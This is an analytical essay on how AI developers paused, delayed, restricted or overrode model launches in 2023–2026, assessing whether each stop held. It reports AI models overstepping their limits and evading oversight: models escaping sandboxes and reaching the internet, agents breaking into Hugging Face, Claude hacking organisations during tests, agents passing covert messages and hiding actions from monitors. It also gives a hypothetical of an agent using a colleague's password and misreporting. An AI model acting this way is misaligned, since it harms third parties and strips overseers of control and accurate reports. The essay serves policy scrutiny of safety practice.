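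Reporting outside the company is more promising where the law gives the company's written rules some force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The same law protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. An employee with a document showing that the company broke a definite rule would be in a fairly strong position, but if the company had promised only to use "holistic judgment", the employee would have little to report beyond a disagreement with management.

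## Stops that held

OpenAI's researchers had no formal veto over GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company kept the model from the public after they raised concerns. It could have chosen a milder option, either releasing the model with extra restrictions or selling it only to selected customers. The form of a stop matters nearly as much as the decision to stop, because a mild stop can leave most of the danger in place.

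A stop holds if the organisation meets the conditions for ending it before going ahead, or abandons the plan for good. By that standard, several AI companies' stops held in 2026, although one was still running in early December. The companies themselves judged whether they had met the conditions.

### From added conditions to a rollback

The table lists the main forms of stop, roughly from mildest to strongest.

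| Form | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Added conditions | Some extra work, and a product that refuses more often | Everyone gets the model, and someone may find a way round the conditions |
| Restricted access | Revenue from everyone outside the chosen group | Misuse by approved users, theft of the weights, and the developer's own use |
| Delay | Sales, and part of the lead over rivals | Staff may go on using the model |
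| Pause of internal use or training | Idle staff and computers, and later successors | Models already on the market, and whatever the paused model has already produced |
| Cancellation | Most of the money spent on finishing the model | Weights that stay on the developer's computers, and successors built from them |
| Rollback | Disruption for customers who rely on the new version | Harm already done, and any fault that the older version shares |

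The order isn't strict. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o took about 24 hours, while a long pause in training can set back every later model. A company can also combine forms by delaying general release while a few customers test the model.

Delay is the easiest kind of stop to waste, because it helps only if the developer uses the time to learn or fix something. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure of its safety properties. That was a good reason to wait, provided that Anthropic used the time to study those properties.

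### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over tests of whether the model stayed within scope and reported back accurately. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, explained that staying within scope means doing only what the user has authorised, and reporting back accurately means telling the user what the model actually did, including anything it couldn't complete.

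Ignoring limits and reporting dishonestly are worse together. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete old files from a shared folder, but it lacks permission to delete some of them. An agent that ignores its limits might look for a colleague's password and use it. If it then reports only that the folder is tidy, nobody has a reason to check how it got in. If it reported what it did, the user would at least have a chance to change the password.

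OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's developer conference to the following day, which made the timing awkward. But OpenAI still had a new flagship model to present, since it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier.

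The decision seems to follow from the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode, since the Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for dishonesty or overstepping.

Newspapers described OpenAI's decision differently. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*, described a delay, while the Otago Daily Times used the stronger word "scraps" in its headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Both can be right, because developers train models in stages. Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, and later training shapes how it behaves. A developer can cancel a finished version and repeat the later training from the same base model. It loses weeks or months of work, but this is much cheaper than repeating pretraining as well. Customers would experience the cancellation and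 retraining as a delay.

Reusing a base model is sensible if the fault came from later training, but if the fault is in the base model itself, the next version may have it too. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. So a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra should have to pass tests that its trainers have never seen.

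The outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but differed on what should follow. Barez called it great news that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short, and said such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process alone. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and argued that slowing development "isn't the point". He wanted governments to set enforceable boundaries. Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

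The comparison with brakes is a little generous to OpenAI. Outsiders can look up how well a car's brakes must work, but OpenAI hasn't told them what score GPT-6.1 Astra needed or what it got. Baronchelli himself noted that the information released so far doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. KTVU's 30 November list of the year's incidents includes the halt and mentions no later release, so the stop had apparently held for two months by then.

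### Eleven days without training

OpenAI already had another stop in effect when it halted GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September, a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, then paused both the training of its most capable models and evaluations in which those models used tools. Neither The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) nor The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* names the person or committee that ordered the pause.

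*Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI used the time to cut its training environments off from the internet. OpenAI tested the new barriers by having teams of AI agents try to break through them. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI used, and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. With these they could escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to pass messages between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The exercise used OpenAI's strongest models, so the pause evidently didn't cover every use of them.

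OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after fixing the flaws and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. It kept the ban on internet access. The company found and closed specific ways out before it restarted, which is fairly good evidence that the pause was worthwhile. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers published a record of that flaw, so at least one of OpenAI's findings can be checked.

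OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a route that takes some effort, and OpenAI trains its models to solve hard problems. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

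The pause held, in that OpenAI resumed training only after making the repairs it described. The restart is harder to judge because the full account came out about three weeks after training had resumed, so anyone who thought the repairs inadequate learned the details too late to object. Even a short list of conditions for restarting, published on the first day of the pause, would have been more useful, because outsiders could have compared it with what OpenAI later did.

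### Anthropic's delay, release pause and 14-day wait

Anthropic announced its stops all at once. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the meantime.

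Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The model didn't exist yet, so the company based the decision on its own readiness rather than on test results. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full a passage explaining that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) than it had at the time. This is an unusually early point to stop, and it has the advantage that nobody can steal or misuse a model that hasn't been trained.

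Anthropic planned a lot of work for the extra weeks. Mathur reports that it has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It is also improving its training data and the tasks models practise on, and before it adopts major new training methods, it is checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

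The second stop is a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, describes it as holding back only some newer models until Anthropic has better classifiers against misuse. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had already come out on 9 November. The pause does not affect existing products, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that the training delay does not either.

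Third, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the wait is experimental and a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors without human guidance. A model with a hidden fault could otherwise pass the fault on to its successors, or help to build something its developers don't understand, before anyone has tested the model properly.

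Two weeks is enough for many automated tests but not for a long laboratory study or for much experience of how the model behaves at work. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so Anthropic only goes without the new model's improvements for two weeks.

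Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. This work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, researchers might use the new model to find loopholes in training tasks so that future models can't earn high scores by cheating. That makes the next model more trustworthy, but probably also more capable, because it has to learn the real skill. The rule would forbid useful safety work if read strictly and allow almost anything if read loosely.

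Amodei rejected a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes developers can build it safely, but said that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time. The promise only states an intention, because it sets no threshold for stopping and doesn't name who would decide.

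The training delay was still in force in early December. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Its decision then will show more about the stop than the first six weeks did.

### Holding back Mythos

In its longest stop of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, then its most powerful model. Amodei announced that Mythos Preview would not be generally released and that "defenders" would get early access, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders*. The site took "defenders" to mean safety researchers, security experts and red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses.

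Giving defenders early access to a model makes sense when it is good at finding security flaws, because attackers could use the same skill. Defenders can then repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders work, so a hospital that takes a year to replace a vulnerable system gets little protection from a few months' notice.

Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches recounts. Anthropic then released the model. The Next Web lists this in a timeline as releasing it "anyway", as if the company had broken its word. But whether the stop worked depends on whether the defenders had made good use of their head start and Anthropic's safeguards were ready. (The US government's suspension of Claude Fable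 5, soon afterwards, was a separate stop.)

A model withheld from the public can still do harm when the company uses it internally. According to KTVU, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Restricting customer access could not have prevented the hacks. That would have required better isolation of the tests or a pause like OpenAI's.

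### What the stops cost

According to Scripps News, Amodei wrote that the setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays". He argues that a six-week delay is substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

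Those figures hold only if the rival keeps going at full speed, and OpenAI didn't. It lost 11 days in September. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had reported in August that the company also paused for two weeks after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In total, OpenAI lost about three and a half weeks. The pauses covered different kinds of training, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic may have fallen behind OpenAI by closer to two or three weeks than six.

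METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reports. If so, stopping all work for six weeks would lose about as much progress as stopping for 12 weeks would have in late 2025. Anthropic postponed only one training run, though, and can keep improving and selling its existing models. Reassigning staff may set the company back more than the delay, because Nolan reports that the first group moved indefinitely and so will be away from model-building for longer than six weeks.

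The Mythos stop was probably the most expensive of these, since Anthropic held back its best model for about four months. OpenAI's losses from stopping GPT-6.1 Astra depend on how much of the work it can reuse. In every case the company still had a strong model on sale and didn't have to withdraw a product that customers relied on. The stops can still be valuable, since a cheap precaution is better than an expensive one that gives the same protection. But they are weak evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant losing its main source of revenue.

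### Are such stops publicity?

Some critics doubt that these stops are genuine. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that reactions to Amodei's September essay ranged from calling it "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to complaining that slowing down was nowhere near enough. The suspicion has an obvious basis, since a company that says its next model needs special precautions also tells investors that the model will be powerful. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it published its November essay, 11 days after they began trading.

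Karpf (2026) objects on different grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that AI companies shouldn't police themselves even if Amodei's concern is genuine. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A sincere leader can still choose a slowdown that suits his company and end it when it no longer does.

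A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might be calling an ordinary gap in its schedule a pause. It could have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training. Another commenter argued that the announcement amounted to more than a delay, because Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

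The best evidence against the publicity reading is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which few members of the public would read. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic disclosed in it that the company had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. The disclosure was among the risks to investors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, and Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the essay, concludes that something really did change.

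OpenAI's disclosures were also poor advertising in some respects. The company admitted that agents had escaped its sandboxes, and it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Halting a flagship the day before a conference for developers who use it is a strange way to seek publicity, although the headlines did make OpenAI look careful.

Anthropic probably had both motives. The prospectus makes it unlikely that the company invented its delay for publicity, but it still chose when and how to announce it. Publicity can also be useful. Amodei hopes that visible good practice will attract staff and customers and push rivals to copy it, which can happen only if people hear about it. But a company can win praise on the day it announces a stop, while the safety benefit depends on what happens in the following weeks, when fewer people are watching.

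### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see that a model isn't on sale. Much less is visible when the stop concerns training or work inside the company.

| Stop | Public evidence that it happened | What the public still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No general release | The test results, the pass mark, and whether staff still use the model |
| OpenAI's September pause | A detailed account, and a public record of the Brotli flaw | Which work went on during the pause, and whether the repairs are sufficient |
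| Anthropic's training delay | The prospectus of 26 October | The original schedule, and the day on which pretraining starts |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Only the company's promise | Which models count, and which research is exempt |
| Mythos restriction | No general release for several months | When the model was ready, and what Anthropic was waiting for |

Staff can check some of this, and one of StanislavKrym's commenters expected somebody to blow the whistle if Anthropic used a public pause as cover for racing ahead. Whistleblowing offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a generous interpretation of "safety research", which an employee might find dubious without being sure it broke a rule.

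Outside evaluators could do better at confirming a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let them work inside the company with access like an employee's. thezvi reports that the evaluators are getting less than that, because full access is expensive and the companies have trade secrets to protect. But confirming a pause should require far less than full access. An evaluator who could read the usage records of Anthropic's computing clusters could probably tell when a large pretraining run began, without seeing the model's weights or training methods.

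## Stops that were overridden, bypassed or redefined

OpenAI and Anthropic say they kept to the stops they announced in 2026. Other launches went ahead despite objections, and critics tend to call them all overrides. The word covers at least five different things, some of which a company can do without breaking any of its rules.

Someone with the authority to decide on a launch may hear an objection, look at the evidence and launch anyway. That may be a bad decision, but it is an override only if the company's rules required a stop.

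A company may also launch without a review that its rules require. This breaks the rule even if the reviewers would have approved, because nobody knew that at the time.

Compressing the tests to meet a deadline is harder to judge. The review still takes place, but the reviewers have less evidence than they otherwise would. However, a faster test isn't necessarily worse.

A company that changes a rule when a system is close to breaking it can launch without technically breaking any rule. Companies do need to revise their rules, so the suspicious changes are those that help a particular model about to launch.

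Finally, the people who could stop a launch may never get to decide on it. An objection may get no further than a middle manager, or a committee with a veto may learn about the launch only afterwards. These cases leave little trace because nobody recorded a refusal.

| What the company did | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the objection on its merits | A dated record in which the decision-maker sets out the objection and the reasons for going ahead | Signs that the decision-maker never saw the objection |
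| Launched without a required review | A rule that covers the launch, and no approval dated before it | An exemption that existed before anyone proposed the launch |
| Compressed the tests | A test plan written before the company chose the date, and a shorter list of tests it finished | The same tests done faster by more people or by software |
| Changed the rule | Two versions of the rule, with a model close to the limit when the company switched | A change the company had planned before it knew the model's results |
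| Withheld the decision | A person with a veto who learned of the launch, or of the objection, too late | Messages or minutes showing that this person knew in time |

Nearly all of this evidence depends on dates, which companies rarely publish. The public cases are therefore based mostly on what staff told reporters and how the companies replied.

### Bard's risk assessment

Google opened Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. The New York Times reported in April that two employees whose job was to review Google's AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper, Jen Gennai, who led the company's Responsible Innovation group, removed the recommendation against launching from their risk assessment and played down the risks it described.

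Gennai told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said the reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. Google told Bloomberg that she had passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

The two accounts can both be true, because Gennai could have added several risks to the list and still removed the sentence that told the leaders not to launch. Without that sentence, the leaders would have to judge for themselves how much the risks mattered, without seeing that two specialists had already done so and advised against launching.

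If the leaders knew about the recommendation and disagreed with it, Google rejected an objection on its merits. If they saw only the edited document, Google kept them from making the decision, or at least the most important part of it. The document's version history and the minutes of the leaders' meeting would show which of these happened.

The force of Gennai's point about experiments depends on whether Google had already exempted them from go/no-go recommendations before Bard, which neither newspaper's account establishes. If it had, the reviewers had gone beyond their role and she was entitled to correct them. If it first applied the exemption to Bard, it changed the rule for a product it was about to launch.

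The leaders almost certainly knew that staff were worried. Bloomberg reported that an employee had posted an internal message in February asking colleagues not to launch Bard, and that nearly 7,000 people had seen it. But a complaint on a message board is easier to dismiss than a formal recommendation from staff whose job is to make one.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve the release of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024 a former OpenAI researcher told the New York Times that in 2022, months before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft had tested an early version of it in Bing in India without the board's approval.

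Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand, although it approved them later.

This is the best documented case of a skipped review, because the company has admitted skipping it. The later approval suggests the board didn't think the test had been very dangerous, and a small trial exposes fewer people than a full launch. But by then the board could no longer prevent the test, and it had a reason to be lenient, because refusing would have amounted to accusing a partner.

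OpenAI's directors seem to have had even less say. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that nobody had told the board about the missing approval. One independent director heard about it from an employee in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Sam Altman nor the company's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it. Keeping quiet may not have broken any rule, since it isn't clear that the directors had to approve a small test, but it deprived them of the chance to object.

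Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Altman also reportedly told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's review. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he denied having said so.

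If these accounts are right, OpenAI's directors and executives were getting false information about whether reviews had taken place, and Toner and Murati found out only because they checked. False information of this kind would be worse than losing an argument about safety, because someone who believes a review has happened has no reason to ask for one.

In May 2024, OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner's public complaint about inaccurate information on safety processes. He said an outside law firm had investigated Altman's dismissal and concluded that the old board didn't act out of concern about product safety or security. That finding concerns the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman and doesn't establish whether they had received accurate accounts of the safety board's approvals.

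### GPT-4o and the shrinking test period

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One employee said that OpenAI had basically failed at the process. A spokeswoman replied that the company hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that the team had completed them, but that the company was rethinking how it conducted them.

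A party invitation shows that OpenAI expected the model to pass, but the company could still have cancelled the party. Stronger evidence would be a test that the team planned and then dropped, or a result that would have changed the decision if it had come in time.

In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that safety staff had worked 20-hour days before the launch of GPT-4o without time to check their work, and that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card that OpenAI published in August rated the model's persuasion "Medium", the highest rating at which its rules then allowed a release. If the sources are right about the later analysis, OpenAI launched a model that it should not have released under its own rules, and didn't know because the tests were rushed; if the system card is right, the launch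 was within the rules despite the rushed tests.

Testing time seems to have shrunk further. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had been given six months with GPT-4 but were getting days with newer models, and that some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

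Automation can compensate for a shorter test period when testers know what they are looking for, since a computer can ask 10,000 prepared questions overnight. It helps less with problems nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a tester takes 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability by chance, and has the same chance of finding it on any day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is 95% for six months and only 11% for one week. OpenAI would need about 26 such testers working independently to have a 95% chance of finding it in a week. It could hire them, or build software that searches as well as they do, so a short test period alone doesn't prove that the company compressed the test, though the company should then be able to say what replaced the missing months.

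Rushed testing was still a problem in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an AISI study of whether a monitor could follow the model's reasoning. AISI did the study "in a limited amount of testing time" and couldn't complete the part in which Astra works as an agent, which is how it would do the most damage. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but it released Astra without the result while relying on monitoring as its second line of defence.

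### Rules that changed close to a launch

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 included persuasion among the dangers the company tested for. OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2 on 15 April 2025, and the next day it released o3, the first launch under the new rules.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the change. A safety researcher at another organisation, speaking anonymously, thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to measure before a release and more ambiguous than a weapons risk. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that combats manipulated media, thought the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, worried about companies dropping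 risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them.

Scoring o3 on the old persuasion test would go a long way towards showing whether Bogen's worry is justified, but the new framework didn't require OpenAI to do so. If OpenAI knew in April 2025 that o3 or its next model would score above Medium, it changed the rule to avoid a stop, but if its models were well below that level, it only dropped a rule that wasn't blocking anything. The Wall Street Journal's account of GPT-4o is a reason for suspicion, because it suggests that the limit was already within reach a year earlier.

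The company announced this change and its reasons in the new framework's change log. What a rule covers can also change without anyone editing it, because whoever decides what counts as a "frontier" model decides which models the rule applies to. In the same week, according to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model.

It is less clear whether OpenAI bypassed a stop when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the company had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and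 that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report for the same model.

The text of OpenAI's table supports the watchdog's reading slightly better. One column describes what makes a risk severe, and another lists the required safeguards. The words about long-range autonomy are in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since the purpose of a safeguard can limit when a company needs it. But OpenAI studies long-range autonomy without having set a threshold for it, so on OpenAI's reading the requirement begins at a level of autonomy that nobody has defined.

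OpenAI published the clarification in the document that justified the launch, which makes it hard to tell whether the company was explaining its rule or changing it. An internal note with the same interpretation, written before anyone knew how GPT-5.3-Codex had scored, would show that OpenAI was explaining the rule.

### A possible Critical model in July

The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked unaided for days, which would seem to meet any definition of long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted the Midas Project's founder asking where the safeguards were now. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. The company might still argue that a test is not a "large-scale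 internal deployment".

Several experts went further and told Nolan that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's rule required a halt to development. OpenAI didn't answer directly. Its spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a report.

The Midas Project's founder thought the models were Critical on a plain reading, but he also saw how OpenAI might dispute this. One way a model can reach the threshold is by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack might not have included the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives control of an operating system's kernel. But a model can also reach the threshold through new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, and this part of the definition has no condition about severity. The dispute would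 then be about whether the attack was new and whether the target was well defended.

In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, as High. The other was the unreleased research model that OpenAI had underestimated and therefore wasn't monitoring. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it can't have rated the research model Critical before then.

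This could have happened in two ways. The Safety Advisory Group may have assessed the research model and judged it below Critical, in which case OpenAI rejected the experts' view on its merits. Or nobody may have asked the group to assess the model until after the attack. The second seems more likely because the company had underestimated the model. The rule about Critical models requires OpenAI to halt only if somebody there first declares a model Critical.

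### What OpenAI specified before releasing Astra

OpenAI did make the declaration for Astra, so to avoid a halt it had to have "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The framework's table refers to an appendix that describes the High standard for High models, but has no such reference for Critical models.

The company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and announced this the next day. It released the model twenty-seven days later. In between, it published its requirements in several pieces.

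| Date | What OpenAI specified | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption and better protection of the weights, and monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra | OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements |
| 18 August | Stronger sandboxes for code that models write, networks in which one breach doesn't open a way to the internet, and a 30-minute target for alerts | Some Astra training and testing went on, a significant number of workloads were still paused, and the largest planned run was on hold |
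| 28 August | New requirements for the largest run, which OpenAI described only in general terms | OpenAI restarted the run |
| 1 September | Safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself | OpenAI named Astra Critical and still held back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | A public summary of the internal Safeguards Report | OpenAI released Astra |

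The better-known two-week pause in reinforcement learning is not in the table. OpenAI described it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't show how the company applied the rule about Critical models.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety, told reporters that staff couldn't proceed with a workload until it met the requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

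OpenAI also gave Astra the Critical rating when it might have avoided doing so. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did observe successful attacks on hardened targets. They gave Astra a goal and the target's source code, and were forbidden to offer ideas. Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. It also took control of a hardened operating system's kernel within 12 hours, the kind of feat that had been in doubt in July.

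### Was the rule met, changed or overridden?

People who accept the timeline above can still disagree about whether OpenAI followed its rule, because that depends on when the duty to halt began and what counts as specifying a standard.

| Reading | When the duty to halt began | When OpenAI specified the standard | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 1 September, when OpenAI named Astra Critical | Before that date | OpenAI never had to halt, and its pauses went beyond the rule |
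| Changed | 7 August, when it couldn't rule out a Critical rating | In stages, as it went along | OpenAI replaced a general halt with a pause for work that fell short |
| Overridden | 7 August at the latest | Never, in any published form | All development of Astra should have stopped |

Several points support the view that OpenAI met the rule. The Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a careful determination takes time, as the mistake about the browser shows. The new controls were in place by 1 September. The rule requires OpenAI to have specified a standard, and doesn't mention publishing it. According to the system card, the internal Safeguards Report informed both the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for the launch, which follows the framework's procedure.

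On this reading, a company can keep developing a dangerous model for as long as it is studying the results. That may be acceptable for a few days, but Astra remained possibly Critical for 25 days, and on 18 August OpenAI confirmed that some of Astra's training was continuing.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in biology. It rated Astra High as a precaution after the model passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests, and said that further laboratory studies might change its mind. If doubt is enough for a High rating in biology, it is not obvious why it isn't enough for a Critical rating in cybersecurity. A Critical rating stops development while a High rating mainly requires safeguards, which could justify requiring stronger evidence, but OpenAI made a Critical rating more disruptive because it considered such models more dangerous.

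People who think OpenAI overrode the rule point to the same continued training. They can add that no document has appeared that is called a Critical standard or serves as one, and that the release came two days after the rating, which left outsiders no time to examine the case. On 1 September the company wouldn't give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

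This reading assumes two things that the text doesn't fully support. One is that a model OpenAI can't clear has already "reached" the Critical level. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during the development of models that the company only forecasts will become Critical, but it doesn't say that their development must halt. The other is that a standard must be public to count, but OpenAI could have specified one internally.

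The evidence suggests that OpenAI changed the rule while applying it. The framework describes a halt to development, but in August the company let some work continue and paused the rest until it met the new requirements. OpenAI also rated Astra Critical without first updating the framework, although it had expected to do so. That expectation was weaker than a promise, but the update was presumably meant to settle the standard before a finished model depended on it. On 18 August OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

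The new rule may well be better than the old one. A total halt would have stopped the tests that established what Astra could do, as well as research on making it safer. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. If OpenAI had published the change as an amendment on 7 August, with the conditions for resuming each kind of work, the complaint would be fairly minor, but the public learned most of this afterwards.

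### Whether the safeguards were good enough

Even if OpenAI specified a standard in time, the main text of its framework also requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the evidence on whether they did is mixed.

OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack, and planted a tempting target in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Four private companies also tried to find jailbreaks for Astra, knowing which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

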